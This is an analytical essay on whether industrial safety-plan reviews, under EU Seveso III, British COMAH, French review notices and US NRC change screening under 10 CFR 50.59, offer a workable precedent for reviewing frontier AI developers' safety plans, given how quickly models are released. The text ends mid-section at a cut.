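# Rapid AI model releases and multi-year reviews of safety plans

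## Safety plans, their reviews and the argument from speed

A safety plan sets out an operator's or developer's hazards, its safeguards and how it manages them. In several hazardous industries, the law requires the operator to write a safety plan and a regulator to review it. Such rules apply to chemical sites with large stocks of dangerous substances throughout the European Union, and similar ones apply to nuclear stations and railways in Britain. The scheduled reviews are years apart, with a maximum gap of five years for the chemical sites and often a longer one for a nuclear licence.

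The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also write safety plans, and researchers often look to the older industries for advice on how governments should treat these plans. A common objection, the argument from speed, is that frontier AI moves faster than those industries. A chemical plant stands for decades, while a developer replaces a frontier model within months, so a regulator who kept to the chemical timetable would be reading about models that were no longer in use. The argument has more parts than it first seems to, and they depend on the kind of plan and the period being measured.

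### Why the operator writes the plan

A government that wants fewer industrial accidents could order every plant to fit a certain valve, or it could limit what may leak from a pipe and let the plant choose the valve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a third method, in which the law requires each firm to identify its hazards, choose its own controls, record both in a written plan and check that its staff follow the plan.

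The main reason to have firms write their own safety plans is that operators know more than any inspector about what can go wrong in their plant and what would prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this method suits industries where firms differ a great deal and where the regulator has trouble measuring the result it wants. Safety from catastrophes is hard to measure, since ten years without an explosion are weak evidence that a plant is safe. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, noted in 2018 that the sources of risk may be complex and unknown to the regulator. They added that regulators tend to combine planning requirements with narrower rules about particular dangers.

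Accidents pushed regulators in the same direction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change in energy, petrochemicals and transport to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies showed that their systems were safe by following set design rules, and critics came to think that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In the United States, the turning point for chemical regulation was the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In 1992, as Coglianese and Lazer recount, the federal workplace safety agency began requiring firms that handle highly hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in their processes and write procedures to guard against it.

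Regulators' powers to act on a review vary widely. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve an operator's safety argument before granting a licence to build or operate. Under the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, the authority examines a large chemical site's plan, tells the operator its conclusions and can forbid the site to open or keep operating. The rules on hazard plans are looser for American meat plants, which write their own plans and put them into use without prior approval. Inspectors may later read a plant's plan and records and find it in breach. An appeal to "the industrial precedent" can therefore mean anything from a licence that requires the regulator's consent to an inspector's right to read the plan and its records.

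The effectiveness of this practice is less certain than its wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues favour bringing it to AI, yet they report little empirical evidence that it works in the industries that already use it. Critics say it creates false assurance, because an adequate safety argument is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Most practitioners consider it effective, but the precedent rests more on their opinion and on long use than on measurement.

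### Four kinds of plan

People in this debate use "safety plan" for documents that cover quite different things.

| Document | What it covers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | One chemical site | The site's hazards, possible major accidents, preventive measures, management system and emergency plans |
| Frontier AI framework | One company and all its most capable models, over time | How the company tests for dangerous abilities, and what it will do when it finds them |
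| Model report | One model | The model's test results and safeguards, and why the company judges its risks acceptable |
| Safety case | One system in a given use | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in that use |

Developers write their frontier AI frameworks without knowing exactly which models they will build. Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. By October 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so, according to Buhl and colleagues.

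The model report applies the framework to a single model. The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the duties in its AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a company following the Code sets out in its framework how much risk it will accept, and each model's report must then show that the model stays within those limits. A developer that released five such models in a year could keep one framework but would write five reports. Many developers also publish system cards, which serve a similar purpose to model reports.

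Unlike a record of tests, a safety case must argue for an outcome. Buhl and colleagues stress that a developer cannot make its case just by showing that it followed its own framework, which could be a poor one. It must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, including why it set the capability thresholds where it did.

No single AI document matches the chemical safety report exactly. Under Seveso III, an operator must demonstrate in one report both that it has a working management system and that particular installations on the site are safe. AI developers cover the management system in the framework and the safety of a particular model in the model report. Anyone comparing chemical and AI plans has to specify which AI document they mean, because a new model needs a new model report but may leave the framework unchanged.

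### Three time spans

The word "review" can cause a similar confusion about time. The *review interval* is the longest time the rules allow between two scheduled reviews of a plan. The *review duration* is the time a reviewer needs to assess one plan or one change. The *release interval* is the time between consecutive frontier model releases by the same developer.

Seveso III sets a review interval of five years but no review duration. It only requires the authority to report its conclusions "within a reasonable period". Leading AI developers release models months apart. Comparing "five years" with "a few months" therefore compares a review interval with a release interval. Whether a regulator could finish reviewing one model before the next appears depends on the review duration.

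A safety plan with a five-year review interval may need updating sooner. Suppose that a British chemical site sent its safety report to the authority in January 2024. Its operator must review the report by January 2029. If the site has a major accident in June 2024, however, the operator must review the report after the accident and revise it where necessary, even though more than four years of the interval remain. Under the British regulation on the *Review of safety reports*, this duty expressly applies "despite" the five-year limit, and new facts can trigger it as well as accidents.

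### The argument in five premises

People worried that law lags behind technology long before frontier AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, which he defined in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he writes that the gap leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no real oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers as having to choose between "reckless action" on too few facts and "paralysis". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the related Collingridge dilemma to AI. The dilemma is that governments can easily steer a technology only until its effects become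 clear, after which change is difficult.

That literature is mostly about making law. The argument from speed grants that a law exists and that the developer has written its plan, and finds the same lag in the review. In full it runs as follows:

1. Operators and regulators review industrial safety plans on a cycle of years.
2. Frontier AI models change materially within months.
3. A safety plan gives assurance only about the system it describes.
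4. Updates between scheduled reviews cannot close the gap between the plan and the system.
5. Nobody can assess a plan for capabilities that do not yet exist.

Therefore the industrial precedent fails for AI.

The first three premises imply that if a review happens once in several years and the model changes materially in the meantime, the reviewed plan describes a model that has changed or gone for most of the interval. A defender of the precedent could answer that developers should keep the plan current between reviews, as chemical operators do, but premise 4 is that this would not be enough. The defender could also answer that a plan might cover future models in advance, as the frameworks try to. The argument rejects this in premise 5, on the ground that a reviewer would have nothing to assess. Without premises 4 and 5, the argument shows only that a plan goes out of date if nobody updates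 it.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Statutes and regulators' records show how often industrial plans come up for review, and release dates and test results show how fast models change. Premise 2 also depends on the definition of a material change. A change is material if it is large enough to require a new look at the plan, and each regime sets its own threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that some of these adjustments are little more than bug fixes. Counting every adjustment as material would make premise 2 true but much less interesting.

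Premise 3 is conceptual because it follows from what a safety plan is for. Buhl and colleagues include this premise in their definition of a safety case, which must state the conditions under which its argument holds. Their sample case for an imaginary model allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those limits, the developer has to write a new case. Applying the premise may still depend on facts about the model. Ball points out that researchers are working on models that keep learning while in use, and with such a model it would be hard to say where the described system ends and a different one begins.

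Premise 4 is an empirical claim, although the word "cannot" makes it sound like a principle. Whether updates can keep a plan current depends on how soon the developer reports a change, how much of the plan the change affects and how long the reviewer takes to review it. Premise 5 is mainly conceptual and depends on what "assess" means. A reviewer cannot test an ability that no model has, but she may still be able to judge a developer's promise about what it will do if the ability appears. It is less clear how she could assess an unforeseen capability that the plan doesn't cover.

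Writers draw different conclusions from the speed of AI development. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, so the law should require AI firms to write and follow their own management plans. Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend safety cases, which they expect to stay useful as the technology changes because developers can choose new methods of proof for each new system. Both compare the plan with a rulebook, which goes out of date faster, whereas the argument from speed compares the plan with the model it covers.

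Ball sees speed as a reason to regulate the company instead of the model, and doubts that a traditional government regulator could adapt fast enough to do it. He proposes that private bodies, under government authority, certify developers that opt in. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to the argument from speed. It argues that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot by themselves control an industry that is complex, fast and dangerous, and that the right frequency of oversight depends on how quickly safety can deteriorate. Yet it takes its remedy from other industries, citing the inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants and the Federal Reserve, which in 2014 had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

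The argument's conclusion must also be specific, because a precedent can fail in more than one way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that critics of the analogy cite AI's fast and uncertain development as one of the differences that undermine it. Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not require the two fields to be closely alike. People can still learn from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI, and a close match is necessary only for transferring a policy directly. The argument from speed is an objection to direct transfer, in this case the proposal that a government adopt the industrial arrangement, in which operators write safety plans and a regulator reviews them periodically, for frontier AI developers.

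## Seveso safety reports: the five-year review and updates triggered by change

The chemical safety report is the usual example behind premise 1, that operators and regulators review industrial safety plans every few years. Seveso III requires a report only from upper-tier sites, whose stocks of dangerous substances reach the higher of its two limits. Lower-tier sites, with stocks between the two limits, have lighter duties.

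### Events that bring a review forward

Article 10(5) of the European Union's directive requires a review every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify one. Either the operator or the authority can start this last kind of review. The new knowledge may come from better ways of assessing a hazard, or from the study of accidents and near misses, which are incidents that could easily have caused harm. It can also come from other sites. For example, if a fire at one refinery revealed a weakness in a common type of valve, refineries elsewhere might have to review their reports.

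Major accidents are too rare to prompt early reviews of many safety reports. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022 among about 11,000 sites, although some cases were still under investigation. Most early reviews must therefore come from new knowledge or changes at the site.

Article 11 covers changes that an operator plans itself. It applies when the operator modifies the site, a storage facility or a process, or alters the type, form or quantity of its dangerous substances, in a way that "could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards". The operator must then review the safety report, update it where necessary and give the authority the details before making the change. Under the European Union's wording, the operator must do the same for its major-accident prevention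 policy, its safety management system and the notification in which it declares what the site holds.

Article 11 always applies if a modification could move a site from the lower tier to the upper tier or back, which the operator can check by comparing its stocks with the listed quantities. Any other change requires a judgement about whether its consequences could be significant. The operator makes that judgement first, because the authority may not yet know about the planned change.

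### Reviewing, updating and resubmitting

People often use "review" for three tasks. *Reviewing* a safety report means checking it against the site and current knowledge. *Updating* it means changing the text, which the operator must do only if the review shows a need. *Resubmitting* it means sending the authority the updated report, or only the updated parts.

An operator must review its safety report at least every five years, but if it finds the report still accurate, the directive does not require it to change the text or send anything. An operator that often modifies its site may update and resubmit parts of its report several times before the first scheduled review. The date of the last scheduled review is therefore a poor guide to how old the text is.

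Article 11 requires the operator to inform the authority in advance, but it sets no number of days and does not require the operator to wait for a reply. Other laws, such as those on planning permission, may do so. The authority must also prohibit the use of any site whose safeguards are seriously deficient, regardless of the review cycle. According to the European Commission, nine countries prohibited the use of 67 sites in all between 2019 and 2022, or 0.6% of the total.

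### The British version

Britain put these duties into national law in regulation 10 of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, usually called COMAH. Under the regulation, headed *Review of safety reports*, an operator works to this timetable:

| Event | When the operator reviews the report | What the operator sends to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Five years pass since the operator last sent the report, or last reviewed it if it did not have to send it | Before the five years end | Any revised text, without delay |
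| A major accident happens at the site | After the accident | Any revised text, without delay |
| New facts, technical knowledge or hazard assessments justify a review | When they justify it | Any revised text, without delay |
| The operator changes its safety management system in a way that could significantly affect accident prevention or the limiting of harm | After the change | Any revised text, without delay |
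| The operator plans a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards | Before the change | Any revised text, before the change |

Britain goes beyond the directive by requiring operators to inform the authority in writing even when they review their report and revise nothing. This lets the authority tell whether an operator has done the review or forgotten it.

The British rule also lists changes to the safety management system as a trigger for review, which Articles 10 and 11 do not. That system includes the procedures, training and division of responsibilities a company uses to keep its site safe. A company can make a site more dangerous without changing its equipment, for example by testing its alarms less often. The timing is looser than for physical changes, because a company reviews its report after rewriting its maintenance procedures but must review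 it before adding a tank.

### A storage tank in year two

The British site imagined earlier, which sent in its safety report in January 2024, shows how these rules work together. This time it has no accident, but in autumn 2025, during the second year of the cycle, the operator decides to add a tank of flammable solvent next to two existing tanks.

The operator first has to decide whether the tank could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. More solvent could fuel a larger fire, and a fire at an existing tank could spread to the new one. The operator concludes that regulation 10 applies and reviews the report before installing the tank.

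The review starts with the parts of the safety report that the tank affects. The site description and list of substances are out of date. The operator has to recalculate how far the heat from a fire would reach in the accident scenarios, and check whether its firefighting water would still be enough for three tanks. It may also have to supply new information for the external emergency plan, which public authorities keep for the area around the site and must review and test at least every three years. The operator revises the affected parts of the report and sends them to the authority before it goes ahead with the change.

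The operator can review the rest of the report later. Suppose the site also has a chlorine store at its far end, which a solvent fire could not reach. The operator does not have to review the pages on chlorine because of the tank, and they can stay as they are until January 2029 unless something else triggers a review. For example, if toxicologists found in 2026 that chlorine was more harmful than the report assumed, that could justify an immediate review. By January 2029 the operator must have reviewed the whole report, including the pages about the tank.

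In Britain, the deadline for the five-year review may move, because the period runs from the day the operator last sent the report to the authority. An operator that submitted a complete new version in 2025 would next reach the limit in 2030. Regulation 10 does not specify whether sending only the revised parts restarts the period.

If the operator considers a change minor, Regulation 10 does not require it to review the safety report or notify the authority. For example, replacing an old tank with a new one of the same size and contents would probably not have significant consequences. Requiring no review is sensible for a single replacement, because a duty to review the report for every new valve would create too much paperwork for the operator and the authority.

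Minor changes can add up, though. Over three years the same operator might move a loading bay, raise a tank's fill level and reroute a drain. It could correctly judge that each change, taken alone, was too small to trigger a review. By 2028, solvent spilled at the loading bay could run down the drain and catch fire beneath the tank, an accident that the safety report does not describe.

### The French review notice

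France designed its five-year review partly to catch this kind of accumulation. Until 2017, French operators had to revise their safety reports every five years. Since then, they have written a shorter document called a review notice. Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée of Ineris, the French national institute for industrial risks, describe the notice in detail in *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments* (2022).

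In the notice, the operator must examine 11 points. Four concern knowledge and rules that have changed since the last report: good practice in the industry, new safety technology, the science of the substances and of fires or explosions, and new legal requirements. Five concern the site's own record: faults that inspectors found, the results of checks on ageing equipment, every modification that could affect the accident scenarios, accidents and failures of safety measures, and lessons from emergency exercises. The last two are what has changed around the site and whether the site needs a new risk analysis.

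Tillier and colleagues rank the list of modifications among the most important of the 11 points. A major modification requires a new safety report at once, but a French operator only has to inform the authority of a minor one. The many minor modifications that can happen in five years could together have major implications. In the loading bay example, the French authority would have received three separate notices of small changes. In the review notice, the operator would have to assess whether the changes together created a new accident scenario.

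In France, a site's surroundings affect how its risk is judged. After an explosion in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, the country brought probabilities into its safety reports. An operator now places each possible accident on a grid according to how likely it is and how many people it could harm, and the position on the grid determines whether the risk is acceptable. If a developer builds flats within reach of a possible fire, the fire could harm more people, and the risk may become unacceptable even though the operator has changed nothing. A rule that applied only to modifications of the site would not cover this case.

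A scheduled review can also raise the standard of safety. In France, an operator must consider new technology, such as faster or more reliable sensors developed over the five years, even if its report describes the existing equipment accurately. Since 2020, following the 2019 accident at the Lubrizol site in Rouen, operators have had to rank the available improvements by how much they would reduce the risk and what they would cost, then state which ones they will install and when. The authority has published no guidance on what to choose because it wants operators to search for the options themselves.

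At the end of the notice, the operator must answer three questions: whether its safety measures are effective or need additions, whether the conclusions of the safety report still hold, and whether the site still suits its surroundings. If all the answers are favourable, the operator makes a light update to the report. Otherwise, it must write a revised version. The authority examines the revised version and may then impose new requirements on the site. The authority reads the notice in both cases and can order a revision if it disagrees.

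The notice has clear advantages over an automatic revision every five years. It covers matters that a French safety report leaves out, such as the history of inspections. It is also a few dozen pages long rather than a few hundred, which saves the operator and the authority time when little has changed. That matters because safety departments are often overloaded.

Extra work arises when much has changed, because the operator must then write both a notice and a revised report, and the authority must read both. Tillier and colleagues expect little extra work for the authority, since the operator uses the notice to explain what is different in the new report. They also point out that inspectors may have to visit the site to check the operator's account. They know the system well and their comparison of the burden is plausible, but it is based on reasoning and page counts, not on recorded working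 hours or a count of how many notices led to a revision.

Their main criticism of both the notice and the older revision is that French law does not explicitly require operators to redo the underlying risk analysis, in which a group goes through each possible event, its causes and the measures against it. An operator could therefore complete all 11 points while relying on an old analysis. Ineris recommends repeating the analysis at least every five years and preferably updating it at every change. Tillier and colleagues think the five-year review is useful as a summary, but that constant work on the report would be better.

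### How many reports, and how many late

In an earlier report, published in 2021, the European Commission counted 5,090 upper-tier sites in 2018, including 353 in the United Kingdom. In 2022, after the United Kingdom had left the European Union, the remaining 27 countries had 11,059 sites across both tiers. About 43% of these, or roughly 4,750, were upper-tier. If their five-year deadlines were spread evenly, about 950 scheduled reviews would fall due each year. On the same assumption, France, which had 725 upper-tier sites in 2020, would have 145 reviews a year.

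It is hard to find out how many of these reviews are late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) required member states to report how many upper-tier sites had not updated their safety reports in the previous five years, but the Commission's summaries of the answers for 2015 to 2018 and 2019 to 2022 do not give the number. The Commission did not ask the question for the reporting period just before 2015. Its *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) states that earlier rounds had shown "no systematic shortcomings" in how operators prepared their reports.

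The nearest published figure is older and measures whether operators submitted safety reports, not whether they keep them up to date. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), which the consultancy wrote for the Commission, records that 83 operators, or 2%, had not submitted a safety report by 2011. Most of these were probably new sites or sites that had recently entered the upper tier. The figure suggests that nearly all operators write a report when they must.

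The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025) requires member states to report by 30 September 2027 how many sites were overdue at the end of 2026. The wording could cause confusion because it refers to reports that operators have not "updated" within five years, while the directive requires an update only where the review shows a need. A country that counted every unchanged report as overdue would overstate the number of overdue sites.

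Public authorities do not always meet their own multi-year deadlines. In 2022, they had not tested 21% of external emergency plans within the three years that the directive allows. Most countries blamed the pandemic, and some mentioned a lack of staff or money. But even before the pandemic, authorities had tested only 77% of the plans in 2015 to 2018 and 60% in 2006 to 2008. Operators may do better with their safety reports, particularly if they fear losing permission to operate, but a legal deadline alone is weak evidence that reviews happen on time.

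Even less is known about how long authorities take to review a report, and the directive does not set a duration. The European Commission's current form has no question about this, so the 2027 answers are unlikely to provide the information. Tillier and colleagues expect the French notice to save the authority time, but they do not estimate how long an examination takes.

### What the five-year limit does

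Premise 1 is correct about the scheduled review but misleading about the system as a whole. Seveso III allows up to five years between complete reviews of a safety report, but Article 11 also requires an operator to review the report before making a significant change to its site. A government that copied only the five-year limit for AI would leave out this requirement. Under a rule like Article 11, a developer would have to review its safety plan before making a significant change, however recently it had last done so. The speed of AI model releases is therefore a stronger objection to the scheduled review than to Article 11. Premise 4 concerns whether such updates could keep pace with releases.

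The scheduled review makes the operator consider minor changes together and look at new houses and new sensors, which single events may not prompt it to do. It also gives the operator another chance to notice a significant change that it missed. A five-year interval is easier to defend in a slow-changing industry, where these problems may take years to build up, than in one where dozens of minor changes could accumulate within months.

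Both the five-year review and the updates triggered by change rely heavily on the operator's judgment. The operator decides whether a planned change is significant, as a nuclear operator does when it screens a change, and in Britain a change it considers minor may never reach the authority under regulation 10. France also requires notice of minor modifications, but the operator still chooses which category a modification belongs to. At the five-year review, the operator judges whether its old conclusions still hold. It has a reason to say they do, because otherwise it faces several hundred pages of work and perhaps new requirements.

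Inspectors provide the main outside check. According to the European Commission, they visited about 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year in 2019 to 2022, and authorities set the frequency for the others based on how dangerous they judged each site to be. An inspector who sees a new tank can ask why it is not in the report, and the authority can then request a review. A new procedure or a slightly higher fill level is much harder to spot. If the operator of the imaginary site had wrongly treated its solvent tank as minor in 2025, and no inspector had questioned it, the authority might not have read about the tank until January 2029.

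## Nuclear licensing: slow first approval, screened changes afterwards

A first licence for an American nuclear reactor can take years to obtain, but once the reactor is running, its operator can make many changes to the plant without asking the regulator first. Chemical operators have a similar freedom under Article 11 of Seveso III, though they must judge for themselves whether a change could have "significant" consequences. American nuclear rules break that judgement down into eight criteria. A regulator of frontier AI could copy this treatment of changes without copying the wait for a licence, so the two should be examined separately.

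### Getting a first licence

In March 2008, the power company Southern Nuclear applied to build and operate two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, allowed early work on the site in August 2009, and its commissioners later approved the project by four votes to one. The NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* dates the licences to 10 February 2012. They came just under 48 months after the application, a timeline that the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project* described as on time. The reactor design kept changing for most of this period, and the NRC approved an amended version in December 2011, two months before it issued the licences.

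NuScale, which designs small reactors, waited longer. It applied for design certification at the end of 2016 and received it in 2023. Certification approves a standard design, so a company that wants to build the reactor must still apply for its own licence.

Some recent approvals have been faster. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that, in the year to May 2026, the NRC approved a further extension of the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months, a record for that type of review. The agency also granted TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. Neither decision is comparable with Vogtle's, because Robinson was an existing plant that the NRC had overseen for decades, and a construction permit does not allow a company to run the reactor it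 builds.

### The 18-month limit

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in May 2025 to speed up licensing. The order blames the lack of new American reactors on the NRC's excessive concern with remote risks and its practice of charging by the hour for reviews. It directs the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. Each deadline runs from the first required step, and the NRC may pause it only if the applicant fails to do its part. Caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover are meant to enforce the deadlines.

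An 18-month limit would have required the NRC to decide on Vogtle by September 2009, but Southern Nuclear submitted a supplement to its application that October.

The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations, a deadline the agency only partly met. It published a final fee rule in June 2026, after proposing a version with fixed caps, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). It also finalised a rule that lets developers that have tested a reactor in a federal demonstration programme use the results in a commercial application. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls this the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

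On 3 November, the NRC published new rules for hearings in which someone contests an application. Applications for new reactors without a pre-approved design usually follow an 18-month schedule, while licence renewals and amendments generally follow a 12-month one (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The rules cover cases that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026.

The NRC published its broadest proposed licensing rule in July 2026, five months after the order's deadline for proposals. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final version. About half of the rules on its list were expected after the November deadline.

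The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports an unusually high number of departures and a White House budget proposal that would cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The NRC says it will still review every application independently. But it could meet its deadlines either by working faster or by examining less, and it will be hard to tell which it did until the reactors have run for some years.

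Even 18 months is longer than the time between a leading AI developer's releases. A regulator that fully reviewed every new model on this timetable would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. The way nuclear regulators handle later changes is therefore a more promising precedent than the way they handle first approval.

### How a plant changes without prior approval

The rule on changes is section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). Its full text is in the government's online edition of the code, eCFR, under *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The NRC set the current criteria in its rule *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999).

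An operator compares each proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, the nuclear version of a safety plan. The report describes the equipment, the procedures and what could go wrong, and gives the calculations showing that the safety equipment would work.

The operator first determines whether an alteration is legally a "change". It is one if it affects a function that the design relies on, how staff or equipment perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Painting a corridor would not count. Adding new electrical loads to a safety system's power supply, or adopting a new fuel design, would go beyond routine maintenance under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance for operators, according to a record of comments on the NRC's website.

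Next, the operator checks the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence. If the change would require different limits, the operator needs a licence amendment. Otherwise it applies the eight criteria, unless a more specific regulation covers that type of change. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator must obtain an amendment before making it.

An imaginary plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could cool the reactor alone after a pipe break. One pump is worn out, and its replacement takes 12 seconds to reach full flow instead of 10. The safety analysis assumes full flow within 15 seconds. The slower start affects a function that the design relies on, so the operator checks the change against the criteria.

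| The operator needs approval if the change would | Does the slower pump meet the criterion? |
|---|---|
| Make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent | No. The pump stands idle until an accident has begun |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | No. The new pump has as good a reliability record as the old one |
| Make the consequences of an accident in the analysis more than minimally worse | No. Full flow still arrives within 15 seconds |
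| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | No. If the new pump fails, the other can still cool the reactor |
| Create the possibility of a type of accident that the analysis does not cover | No. The pump adds no new way for an accident to start |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the analysis does not cover | No. The analysis already covers the loss of one pump |
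| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No. The limits for the fuel, cooling circuit and containment building stay the same |
| Depart from the methods of calculation in the safety analysis | No. The engineers use the same calculation as before |

The operator may therefore install the pump without approval. It must write an evaluation explaining why the change needs no amendment and keep the record for as long as it holds the licence. It must keep records of changes to procedures for five years.

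The operator must also send the NRC a brief description of its changes, with a summary of each evaluation, at least every 24 months. The NRC might receive the report on the pump two years after the installation, although inspectors stationed at the plant could find out sooner. For a combined licence, the kind that Vogtle received, the company must report at least every six months from its application until the NRC makes the finding that allows the reactor to operate, which is also the period when the design is likely to change most.

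The operator must also keep the safety analysis report up to date. Between updates, it must treat the report as already including the changes it has evaluated since the last one. If it later wanted to alter the pumps' power supply, it would have to evaluate that change with the 12-second pump now in place as the starting point. This makes it easier to notice when several small changes combine to create a new hazard, as they did with the loading bay and drain at the imaginary chemical site. Small increases in risk can still add up, because each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

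### The same replacement with a different result

Now suppose the operator replaces both pumps with new ones whose digital speed controllers run the same software. The new pumps deliver the same flow as the old ones and start just as quickly, but a software fault could now stop both at once. The safety analysis covers the failure of one pump and assumes the other will keep working.

The change meets the criterion on malfunctions with a new result, so the operator must apply for a licence amendment. The NRC might well grant it, since the controllers could be more reliable than the old equipment or the operator could add a backup that uses different software. Section 50.59 determines only whether the operator may make the decision alone. If the amendment followed the 12-month schedule, the operator would get its new pumps about a year later than with the simpler replacement.

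A test of this kind can send too many changes to the regulator. Vogtle's licences relied on a certified design, and altering some parts of the design description required the NRC's approval. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC now accepts that some of the change requests during Vogtle's construction may not have been important to safety, and it proposes to give operators more freedom over such details. An AI safety plan could create the same problem if it fixed details that had little to do with risk and required a new review whenever one changed.

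### Periodic reviews of the whole plant

Screening covers one change at a time, so many countries also require a periodic safety review, commonly every ten years. The operator re-examines the whole plant, including the ageing of its equipment, the combined effect of past modifications, and any gaps against modern standards. The review serves much the same purpose as the French review notice for chemical sites, but happens half as often.

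The United States does not require this ten-year review. It relies on continuous oversight and on licence renewals, which currently last up to 20 years. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would raise that limit to 40 years, arguing that operators have been finding and fixing ageing problems in good time. If the NRC is right, a long gap between complete reviews is acceptable because the checks in between have a good record. AI developers and their regulators have no comparable record to justify such a gap.

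### What the screening depends on

The engineers could easily dismiss the slower pump's two-second delay because the plant's detailed baseline analysis showed how soon the cooling water had to arrive. Six of the eight criteria depend on such an analysis, since they compare a change with accidents or malfunctions that the operator has already evaluated.

AI developers' model reports provide part of such a baseline, because developers can repeat the reported tests on the next model. But the reports do not usually list the ways the model could cause harm, with an estimated frequency and severity for each. Without those estimates, nobody could tell whether a new model made a particular harm "more than minimally" more likely.

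The pump also went into a plant that otherwise stayed the same. Similarly, an AI developer might change the filter that screens requests to an existing model. But a newly trained model replaces the part of the system that creates most of the hazard. Its closest nuclear counterpart is probably a new reactor design, which needs its own licence or certification.

Finally, the engineers could predict the pump's effect before they installed it. The criterion on methods of calculation protects such predictions by stopping an operator from switching to an unapproved method that gives a more convenient answer. An AI developer, by contrast, learns much of what a new model can do by testing it after training. It could still screen the model if the rule treated release or internal deployment, rather than training, as the change. But tests are better at finding an ability than at showing that a model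 lacks one, so the developer would struggle to rule out a harm that its analysis did not cover. A cautious developer would often have to send a new model for full review for that reason alone.

The NRC has met a milder form of these problems with new types of reactor. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency's July 2026 proposal, contrasts existing plants, which have decades of operating data, with advanced reactors, which often lack extensive experimental data at the time of their first licence application. The NRC proposes to let operators change their calculation methods without approval if they check those methods under a programme it has already approved. The agency would then review how an operator establishes that a method is reliable, instead of every new version of the method. It considers a single generic programme inappropriate because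 reactors and methods vary so much, so it would approve a separate programme for each method.

The same proposal would let operators use calculated risk figures, such as the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change increases the likelihood of an accident or malfunction no more than minimally. This would let operators decide more on their own, but the NRC would also require more evidence about their methods. An operator could use these figures only if its risk model fully covered the change and the NRC had accepted that model in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and backup protections.

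The NRC acknowledged in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the eight criteria, which were written for older reactors, "may not readily apply" to plants whose safety analysis relies more heavily on calculated probabilities. The agency endorsed a different set of tests for those plants, although an operator needs an exemption to use them. The NRC kept the idea of screening changes even where the original criteria did not fit well, which suggests that AI would need its own criteria but not necessarily a different system.

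### Screening the safeguards instead

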